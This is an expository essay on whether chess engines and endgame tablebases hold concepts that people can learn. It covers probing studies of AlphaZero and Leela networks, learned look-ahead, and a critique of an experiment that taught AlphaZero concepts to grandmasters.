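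Neither a complete lookup table nor a pure search program is practical for the whole of chess. Van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of 10^50 legal positions and allow 10 bytes for each, so the table would take up 10^51 bytes. The search program would need only about 10,000 bytes of code, but nobody could wait for it to finish. They argue that the cheapest computer able to do the job should run a program between these extremes. Near either extreme, a small increase in memory use or running time greatly reduces the other, though the savings shrink as one moves further away.

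This is a better argument for compact programs than for intelligible ones. Van Emden and Vellino sketch the trade-off but don't measure actual programs. A neural network trained to imitate a tablebase could also fall in the middle, with less memory than the table and less calculation than the full search, but a person couldn't simply read off whatever concepts it might contain. Michie was more cautious than the diagram suggests, since he treated the existence of a human window as something to establish separately for each task.

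Michie also had practical reasons to care. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators as supervisors. They could not understand what the computer was doing, so at first they were tempted to step in when it was working well. Once they learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have. The commentators in Seoul went through much the same sequence with AlphaGo. Michie wanted to build programs around ideas that their supervisors could follow, and he chose chess endings to learn how.

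### What people have got out of the tables

A year after the failure in Toronto, Walter Browne, the United States champion, tried the same ending against Thompson's chess machine Belle. Under the usual rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. According to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*, Browne stopped the first game after 45 moves and conceded the draw. *Mark Rubery Chess* recounts that he prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50.

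Haworth's list shows that perfect play needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, wherever the pieces start. Browne therefore took at least 19 more moves than necessary and still beat a perfect defence. DavidMMIX points out that in the last 16 moves Browne repeatedly put Belle in zugzwang, a situation where any move makes things worse and passing is illegal. Zugzwang is an old chess idea that applies in many endings. Browne's win is good evidence that the ending has a human window, although one player's success doesn't show how easily others could learn the method.

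The English grandmaster John Nunn went much further, working through more than twenty of Thompson's endings in three books published between 1992 and 1995 and turning the tables into advice that players could use. Haworth credits Nunn with doing as much as anyone to extract higher-level information from the raw data. Rubery mentions one of the results, a "third-rank defence" in which the side with the rook uses it to hold the attacking king back along the third rank. A defender who knows the pattern can aim for it without memorising any of the 4 million entries.

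Tables can also correct reasons that experts already give. ChessBase's notes to an ending with queen and pawn against queen include a queen move that the grandmasters Pal Benko and Leonid Shamkovich had both marked as strong. Belle's table showed that it threw away the win. The annotator explains that the queen controlled more of the board from its original square. Three quiet king moves would have kept the win, and the annotator points out that each clears a square from which the queen could answer a check with one of its own. As with an evaluation bar, a person found the reason after the machine had evaluated the move. The table's result was certain, but the person's explanation still needs to be tested in other positions.

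Computers can also help look for the rules. In 1979 Ross Quinlan applied a program that learns decision trees to endings with rook against knight. In one of his problems, the positions reduced to 647 cases, each described by seven features with two or three possible values. In 1987 Alen Shapiro did something similar for a pawn about to promote against a rook, combining rules from the computer with what human experts told him. A person can read a decision tree as a series of questions about the board if the features mean something to a chess player and the tree is small.

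All these successes come from fairly small endings, and none comes close to a 517-move win. Haworth once hoped that chess principles might explain the record lines. Krabbé quoted this hope in 2014 and thought it very unlikely to come true. The August 2014 version of Haworth's list describes the positions more cautiously, as "the greatest challenge to explain in chess terms".

### Could a perfect line have no short explanation?

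In one sense, every tablebase has a short explanation, because a small program containing the rules of chess and the procedure for working backwards can generate every move in it. The long lines therefore differ from a record of coin tosses, which usually has no description much shorter than itself. But no person could run the program by hand. The claim that a perfect line has no short explanation must therefore mean that no short explanation is quick enough for a person to use or, in Michie's terms, that the ending has no human window.

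In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, any method for finding the winner in every position must in the worst case take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no quick set of rules can cover every position. The theorem leaves open whether a particular ending on the ordinary board has a usable method.

Evidence that a single ending has no explanation would have to come from failed attempts to find one. Krabbé's failure is weak evidence, because he studied one line without any special training. The evidence would be stronger if programs like Quinlan's needed more and more rules as they became more accurate, until the rules took up nearly as much space as the table. It would also be stronger if grandmasters spent months with the table for queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, and still could not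 tell which of two won positions was closer to conversion. Even then, somebody might later notice a feature that everyone had missed.

Success would be easier to recognise, because a player with a working method could beat the table's defence from unfamiliar positions. Any win should count, however long it takes. The fastest of several winning moves may be fastest because of a detail 200 moves later, so there could be no short reason for choosing it, even in an ending that people had learned to play well.

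Some explanations may cover only part of a win. ChessBase describes an eight-piece position in which White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning ending. White's king first travels behind the pawns to h6 and then down to f2, which takes 129 moves. It then goes back through h6 and f8 to the other side of the board, where threats of mate win a bishop. This short outline makes the line much easier to follow, but it leaves out the reason for the detour to f2, and a player who knew only the outline would probably fail to win.

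## Do engines use concepts people lack, or do they only calculate further?

A tablebase contains no ideas about chess, so when one of its moves is puzzling, the cause is either complete calculation or what it was built to count. A puzzling engine move has more possible causes, and a single position is rarely enough to identify the right one.

### Five sources of a puzzling move

When an engine plays a move that people can't explain, it may have calculated further than a person can. It may weigh familiar concepts differently, for instance by treating an exposed king as worse than a lost pawn when most players would rather keep the pawn. It may have a different goal, as AlphaGo did in playing to win regardless of the margin. It may use a concept that people lack, or the move may be a mistake. Each explanation should leave different evidence.

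| Source of the move | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| More calculation | With its search cut short, the engine chooses something else. A person who plays through the line sees a concrete gain at the end. |
| Familiar concepts, different weights | The engine rates the move highly with little or no search. A formula built only from human concepts makes the same choice once someone adjusts its weights. |
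| A different goal | The move looks poor by the person's goal and good by the engine's. An engine trained for the person's goal plays the expected move. |
| A concept people lack | The engine rates such moves highly in many related positions with little search, and no weighting of human concepts predicts which positions. People who learn the pattern find better moves in new positions. |
| An error | A longer search, an independent engine or a tablebase rejects the move. |

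Ruling out an error first makes sense because the other explanations assume that the move serves the engine's goal. Differences in goal are easy to overlook in chess, where everyone wants to win. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions on the assumption of optimal play. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, and another also draws against perfect defence but wins if the opponent misses a difficult reply. The second move is clearly better against a human. An engine that assumes a perfect opponent values both moves equally, so it may play the first and puzzle a commentator who has noticed the trap.

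A move can also depend on both further calculation and a concept people lack. AlphaGo chose move 37 only after searching, which points to calculation. But the search stopped long before the end of the game, so the choice also rested on the value network's judgements of the positions the search had reached. Those judgements may have drawn on an unfamiliar concept. To find out what goes into such judgements, researchers have to look inside the network.

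### Looking for human concepts inside a network

A neural network processes a position in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's internal activity, usually written z. To test whether a layer represents a concept, researchers collect positions with and without it, record z for each, and look for a list of weights v such that

v · z (concept present) > v · z (concept absent)

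for as many pairs of positions as possible. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The weights form a concept vector, and the classifier that uses them is a probe.

In a simplified example, the layer has only three numbers and the concept is a knight outpost, an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't drive the knight away. A position with an outpost gives z = (2, 1, 3) and one without gives z = (1, 2, 3). The weights v = (1, −1, 0) separate the two positions, scoring them 1 and −1. The probe has found something useful only if the same weights also work on positions that weren't used to choose them.

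The classic study of this kind is by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Each layer they examined produced 16,384 numbers, enough for a careless probe to fit coincidences. They therefore chose v and a constant b to minimise

average of (v · z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of |vᵢ| + |b|)

where c is the true value of the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can draw on only a small part of the layer.

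As a control, they also ran the probes on the raw board. Every concept is a function of where the pieces stand, so a network can't add information about a position. It can only make the information easier to extract, much as unscrambling the pixels of a photograph does. If a simple probe can read a concept from layer 10 but not from the raw board, the network has done part of the computation. As a second control, they trained the probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything.

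McGrath and colleagues tested the layers of AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts at many points over a million training steps, using positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten formula, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 narrower features, such as forks and pins. Many of them could be read from the network. Many began to emerge around step 32,000, and by step 64,000 a probe on the tenth of the network's 20 layers could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's overall score. When the researchers used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output, piece values dominated early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

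AlphaZero learned entirely by self-play, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. A second training run produced much the same pattern. This is strong evidence of a large overlap between what machines and people represent.

Unfamiliar concepts could explain some of the quarter of the variation that the probe missed, but the largest errors had an ordinary explanation. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish 8's formula did, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. The ratings differed because Stockfish's search would normally play out the exchange before applying the formula, while AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to take the coming capture into account.

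McGrath and colleagues caution that a high probe score shows only a correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies the concept, and even if it represents the concept itself, it may not use it to choose moves. A low score is also hard to interpret. Many of the concepts their probes couldn't detect concerned pawns, possibly as a side effect of the penalty, since a board usually has more pawns than any other type of piece and the probe has to account for them all.

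### Are the deeper layers alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) use low scores to support the much bolder claim that a chess network's early layers encode human chess concepts, while its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". The network, which other researchers had trained on Stockfish's evaluations, has 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it plays at roughly grandmaster level without any search.

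The researchers chose six concepts and took examples from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess. They then built a second set of 240 positions from Chess960 (also called Fischer Random chess), 40 for each concept, labelled by experts rated above 2200. Chess960 shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised openings useless, so a network that had learned a concept itself, and not just its usual setting, should still represent it in these games.

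Lomasov and colleagues compared a sparse concept vector like the one above with two other probes, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present. The concept vector did best on standard chess.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
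| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

They also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, the concept vector's accuracy was around 80–85% for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%. If half the examples contain the concept, guessing would be 50% accurate. They concluded that the representations that win games diverge from those that match human thinking.

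The fall is probably real, because it shows up across the six concepts and with all three probes. But a low score at layer 15 means only that the probes couldn't find the concept there. The network may have used the information and then discarded it. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall in AlphaZero, where threats and the difference in material were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later. They suggested that these were intermediate results, which the network either dropped after use or stored in a more complex form. In Leela, probes can read the squares of later moves in a combination, but their accuracy also drops sharply at the last layer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* attributes this drop to the network's outputs depending mostly on the next move, which is no reason to call the last layer alien.

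Lomasov and colleagues may also have missed concepts by probing the wrong part of the network's encoding. The network encodes a position as 79 items, called tokens, each with its own set of numbers. Two of the three probes read only the token from which the network computes its rating of the chosen move. By layer 15 that token may hold little besides the rating, even if an outpost is still readable from other tokens. The third probe, a small neural network, read all 79 tokens, but it scored only 57–67% on standard chess to begin with, so its decline is weak evidence.

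An engine may also represent a familiar concept under a different description from the one researchers test for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Simple probes could read the board from the network's internal activity when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours", but not when they labelled them black and white. Researchers who tried only black and white might have concluded that the network represented the board in some exotic way.

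Other methods have found familiar concepts in the late layers of Leela's networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* feeds the activity after each layer into the part of the network that chooses the move, which shows what Leela would play if it stopped there. The middle layers favour threats against the opponent's king, while the late layers give more weight to the safety of Leela's own king. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks Leela's BT4 network into thousands of components called features. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation, and gave the main type an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for single neurons. One feature near the end of the network responds to squares where the player's own queen or rook could give check. Nobody could make sense of some features, possibly because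 they represent something unfamiliar and possibly because the decomposition is imperfect. These findings don't refute Lomasov and colleagues, because the networks are different, but they are evidence against a general rule that a chess network's concepts become alien in its deeper layers.

Lomasov and colleagues describe a drop of 10–20% on Chess960, but across all three probes the scores for individual concepts fall by only 1 to 12 percentage points. With 40 examples of each concept, chance alone could produce much of that drop. If a probe recognises 30 of 40 outposts, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The low scores after training on Chess960 alone may simply reflect how few examples the probes had to learn from.

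Lomasov and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probe could be at fault. A probe trained on standard chess may learn to associate an outpost with the pawn structures that usually surround it, and then fail when those are missing, whatever the network represents. Running the same probe on the raw board would have helped separate the two explanations. If it lost as much accuracy there, the drop would not be evidence about the network. They report neither this control nor one with an untrained network.

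The experiment by Lomasov and colleagues also does not show that a network becomes less human as it becomes stronger, because it compared layers within one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. As AlphaZero grew stronger during training, many human concepts became easier to read from it. Their network is also the wrong one for studying superhuman knowledge. They credit it with a rating of 2750, about the level of an elite grandmaster. *Chessformer* puts it at 2299 on a different scale, slightly below a Leela network that also played without search. Even if human concepts did vanish from its deeper layers, something unfamiliar would not necessarily have replaced them.

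### Looking ahead without search

Leela's network does some calculating of its own. This complicates the question of whether engines have concepts or only calculate, which assumes that calculation happens in the search and judgement in the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network with the search turned off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were most likely to require looking ahead.

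In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should matter before anyone has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the board that spoils the combination, chosen so that it alters the strong network's move but hardly affects the weaker one's.
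2. Run the network on both boards and record its activity for every square at every layer.
3. Run it again on the original board, but at one layer replace the activity for one square with the activity from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Replacing the activity for the square where the third half-move would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, the effect was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

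They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third half-move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the probability by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the destination of the third half-move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a network with random parameters. A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information, but patching and zeroing can, because they change the network's output.

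Jenner and colleagues had shown that Leela's network looks ahead along one line in difficult tactical positions, but not that it compares lines, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good moves nearly equal probability. Disrupting the third half-move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the network seems to compare lines. The paper also found traces of the fifth half-move and much fainter traces of the seventh. It leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

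*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* adds that the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. In an average position, the 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves overlapped by only 7%. When the network clearly favored one move, the overlap was under 2%.

Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's intermediate layers had the right move but the final output was wrong. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Patching and probing showed that the look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. When the researchers adjusted activity at a late layer to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela's normal search also corrects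 most of the errors.

These quiet moves probably result from giving a familiar concept, safety, too much weight in positions where it should give way, though a commentator might well look for a subtle positional idea behind them. In terms of the five sources, that is an error caused by different weights. The network BT4 provides an even plainer case. In one position White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but BT4 gave the move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off a feature that only registers White's pawn on g2, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6%. They traced the low initial probability to an excessive weight on defence.

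*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives evidence that the layer where a chess network does a computation is a poor guide to how many moves ahead the network is calculating. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation behind forks deeper by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer in the eight-layer network. Stronger people also plan further ahead, but the computation behind quiet moves and even blunders moved deeper as well, and mates in three did not shift more than mates in one.

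Players usually contrast calculation, which works through concrete moves, with intuition, which judges a position at a glance. Learned look-ahead has features of both. The network produces its answer in a single pass, which resembles intuition, but during that pass it represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the next one. Training on search results probably encourages this, since in sharp positions the policy network can match those results better by working out part of the line itself.

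The look-ahead found so far extends seven half-moves, far less than a full search explores, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from tactical puzzles. Ciancarini and Pareschi treat calculation and strategic planning as separate stages of reasoning, and define planning as organising moves around goals beyond the immediate tactics. The experiments on Leela concern calculation and provide little evidence about whether the network plans in that sense.

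They do weaken one of the observations in the first table. An engine that finds a puzzling move with its search turned off may be using a concept, or it may have calculated a short combination inside the network. Researchers who find a promising vector can check for this by collecting positions that score highly on it and comparing the best continuations. If these all depend on the same three-move trick, the vector probably represents the trick. If the continuations have little in common move by move, and the vector still helps to pick out the right plan, it is a better candidate for a concept.

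## Can an engine's concepts be extracted and taught to grandmasters?

The direct way to test whether people can use a promising concept vector is to teach it to very strong players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They released a preprint in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since.

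### From a search tree to a vector

Probing usually starts with a human concept and looks for it inside the network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that have no name, so they needed examples that didn't depend on human labels. They took these from AlphaZero's search, which produces one preferred line in each position and many others that it explored and rejected. If there was a reason for the preference, some pattern of activity inside the network should be consistently stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

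They looked for such patterns in positions likely to involve advanced knowledge. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61%, and kept positions where the two policy networks preferred different moves. For each position they then looked for the weights v that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t and j

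where z⁺(t) is the activity in one layer after t half-moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the activity at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after j half-moves. Minimising the total size of the weights keeps the vector sparse, with most weights at zero, which is how Schut and colleagues try to leave out whatever doesn't belong to the concept.

Suppose the layer has three numbers and the lines are two half-moves long.

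| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 half-move | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| After 2 half-moves | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

Taken literally, the conditions allow v = (0, 0, 0), which gives both lines a score of zero, so a working version needs a margin. If the preferred line has to score at least 1 higher at each step, v = (1, 0, 0) works, with leads of 1 and 2, and so does v = (2, 1, 0), with leads of 2 and 3. The procedure picks (1, 0, 0) because its weights add up to 1 instead of 3, so the other two numbers don't affect the score.

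A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. In those cases the relevant activity should be lower along the preferred line, so Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also skip pairs of lines with similar search ratings, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The search from one position supplies far fewer conditions than the layer has numbers, so many vectors will satisfy them by coincidence. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply only to a single position, and they used two filters to remove these.

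### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector also separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They then trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of the prototypes to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest.

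The student had to be able to play chess without already having the concept, so Schut and colleagues used the latest version from AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student's play in new prototypes by the same amount as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

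The control also showed that students trained on a concept's prototypes did better than students trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good teaching material in general, and some of what the students learned from them had little to do with the concept. People who study the prototypes could also improve for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

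This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues give that figure together with the 20% rule, so many candidates may have dropped out because they had no suitable student, not because a student failed to learn them.

### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter tests novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and worked out the main directions in which the activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is

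error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

where the error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the closest match. For example, take v = (1, 2, 3) and k = 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0, 0), the closest match is (1, 0, 0), and the error is 2² + 3² = 13. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 0, 1), the closest match is (0, 0, 3), and the error is 1² + 2² = 5. The novelty score is 8. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried, and this removed another 27.1%. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would survive the first filter and 175 the second.

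The evidence that AlphaZero's games contain anything new comes from a simpler comparison. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. Using 17,184 positions, Schut and colleagues found a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games at layer 19. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy part of the network, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. On the raw board, the rank was slightly higher for human games, at 730 compared with 728. They conclude that the gap in the later layers doesn't come from AlphaZero simply reaching more varied positions.

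AlphaZero's games produce about 5% more independent patterns of activity at layer 19 than human games do, but the comparison doesn't show that any of the 412 extra patterns is a concept or helps anyone play better. AlphaZero's network may respond in more varied ways to positions from its own games because it trained on them. Comparing two separate samples of human games would show how much the number of patterns varies by chance.

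The check on the raw board is also weaker than it looks, because rank at the input doesn't reflect combinations of features. Suppose each position in one set has either an advanced knight or an exposed king, but not both, while a second set also includes positions with both. The two sets have the same rank at the input, since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if part of the network responds only when both features are present, the second set will have a higher rank in that layer. The extra directions in AlphaZero's games could therefore come from unusual combinations of familiar features rather than from ideas alien to humans.

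### Four grandmasters, three phases

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't say who got which score. Kramnik had already published research on AlphaZero with three of these researchers, so at least one of the four grandmasters was used to its style of play.

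In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some of its calculations. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to phase 1 or phase 3. The grandmasters were not told what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

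The preprint gives the scores as percentages, which rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. The journal version gives the counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

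The fourth grandmaster's 44% in the preprint corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles, so the journal version seems to have dropped one. The journal version still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's score, but 7 of 15 would make the improvement 9 points.

### A bishop that goes to e3 by way of g5

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead. If Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase it away, the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

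The position of Black's h-pawn determines who stands better in a line that Schut and colleagues give from AlphaZero's calculations. White's queen wins a pawn in the centre, and Black replies with a knight move that leaves the queen under attack. White captures the knight and gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

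A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move to d2. In one of AlphaZero's lines, the main idea comes five moves later, when White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the plan "not natural" after seeing it. On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against weaknesses to improve the player's pieces and restrain the opponent, which would fit a large share of good chess. Their graph of the vector's links to human concepts connects it with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Both links fit the positions, but a coach would have trouble basing a lesson on them.

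The moves in the two puzzles are very different, so the vector probably doesn't represent one repeated trick. But the grandmaster may not have been missing a concept. According to the Lichess post, people often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they overlook a critical move in their calculation. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is an old idea. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster may instead have missed the queen sacrifice several moves later, in which case AlphaZero had simply calculated further.

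After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players solved more puzzles for 8 of the 13 concepts, the same number for 3, and fewer for 2. Where a player did worse, the new puzzles may have been harder, or the player may have been overthinking, a possibility Schut and colleagues mention. A player who has just seen several natural moves rejected may start to distrust natural moves even when they are good.

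### How strong is the evidence?

The total improvement is 11 puzzles, and one grandmaster accounts for five of them. If every puzzle counts as an independent trial, the gain is 22 percentage points, give or take 18. Without that grandmaster, the gain is 16 points, give or take 21, so chance alone could explain it. The real margins are probably wider, because puzzles for the same concept and the same player aren't independent.

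Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average matches the total gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, but the standard error is too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses. Given that total, the results vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one, and even then the standard error is 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 7 using the published standard error. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the paper suggests.

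The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem than the small sample. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the phase 1 puzzles. By the end of phase 2 they had learned that the natural move was usually wrong in this set, so looking for a strange move was a sensible strategy in phase 3 whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement, though they suggest that top players are less open to such priming because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That may be true in their own games, but there they never know in advance that the right move is a strange one.

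Schut and colleagues controlled for this in their neural-network students by training others on random positions. They could have had a control for the human students too, even with only four players. Each grandmaster had studied different concepts, so each could also have been tested on another player's puzzles. If the grandmasters had improved equally on concepts they had never studied, they would have learned AlphaZero's style, or simply what kind of answer to expect. Improvement only on their own concepts would have made the case for concept learning far stronger.

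Scoring answers by whether they match AlphaZero's move also makes it hard to tell whether a player has improved at chess or only at imitating AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its move is usually a good standard. But where two moves are about equally good, a player who has learned which kind of move AlphaZero chooses will score higher without playing better. Schut and colleagues have published the puzzles, so anyone can use another engine to check whether AlphaZero's moves were the best. They have not released AlphaZero, which is proprietary, or, for privacy reasons, the grandmasters' individual answers, so outsiders cannot check whether some of the answers marked wrong were just as good.

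The filters select concepts that a weaker network can learn from a small number of examples, so they would probably have removed any concept too complicated to learn from a few dozen positions before a grandmaster saw it. The method also looks only for sparse vectors in two late layers. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts.

It is also unclear whether the first filter helps to find concepts that people can learn. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes teaching one AI with another as a promising way to identify them. To test this, researchers would have to teach grandmasters some concepts that failed the filter and see whether they learned those less well. The paper's own experiment, which didn't involve chess, is better evidence that people can pass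 on a machine's discovery. Players preferred to learn from those who used the machine's strategy, and by the last generation every human player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. The paper adds that such shifts may happen only under a fairly narrow range of conditions.

Schut and colleagues vary in how much they claim. In the preprint, they presented the study as showing that top players can learn the concepts, and in the journal abstract they still say that such teaching "is possible at the highest human level". Their more cautious descriptions fit the evidence better. In the body of the paper, they describe the result as only a proof of concept and ask for a larger study, and in a version of the abstract on their Oxford research group's website, they call the work a "preliminary human study".

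Researchers have had more success building on the extraction of concepts than on the teaching. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the contrast between chosen and rejected lines to Leela, whose network anyone can download, and sorts the patterns it finds into a taxonomy. A group with access to a few dozen grandmasters, or even strong amateurs, could use such patterns to repeat the human test without AlphaZero.

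### Do machine concepts need new words?

Schut and colleagues taught entirely by example, partly because they could not state exactly what they were teaching. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for machine concepts like these. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to share a concept. Chess players can discuss each other's games quickly because they have terms such as *fork* and *pin*, developed over many years of playing and talking. They would need new terms to discuss AlphaZero's ideas as quickly.

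A useful word has to be at the right level of detail. A full record of the network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone, while the remark that AlphaZero "doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict a move. Words can also be combined, as *house* is in *houseboat*. And a new word helps people avoid assuming that a network's concept is the same as a human one it resembles. Researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it an unfamiliar label, as a reminder that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours.

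Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, although some people expect it to close by itself as models improve. In chess both could happen at once, since human concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero as it trained, and it may have acquired unfamiliar ones in the same period. To people who would prefer an exact map of everything in the network, they reply that biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain its behaviour from that alone. Chess tablebases support this reply, since they are complete and exact but explain very little.

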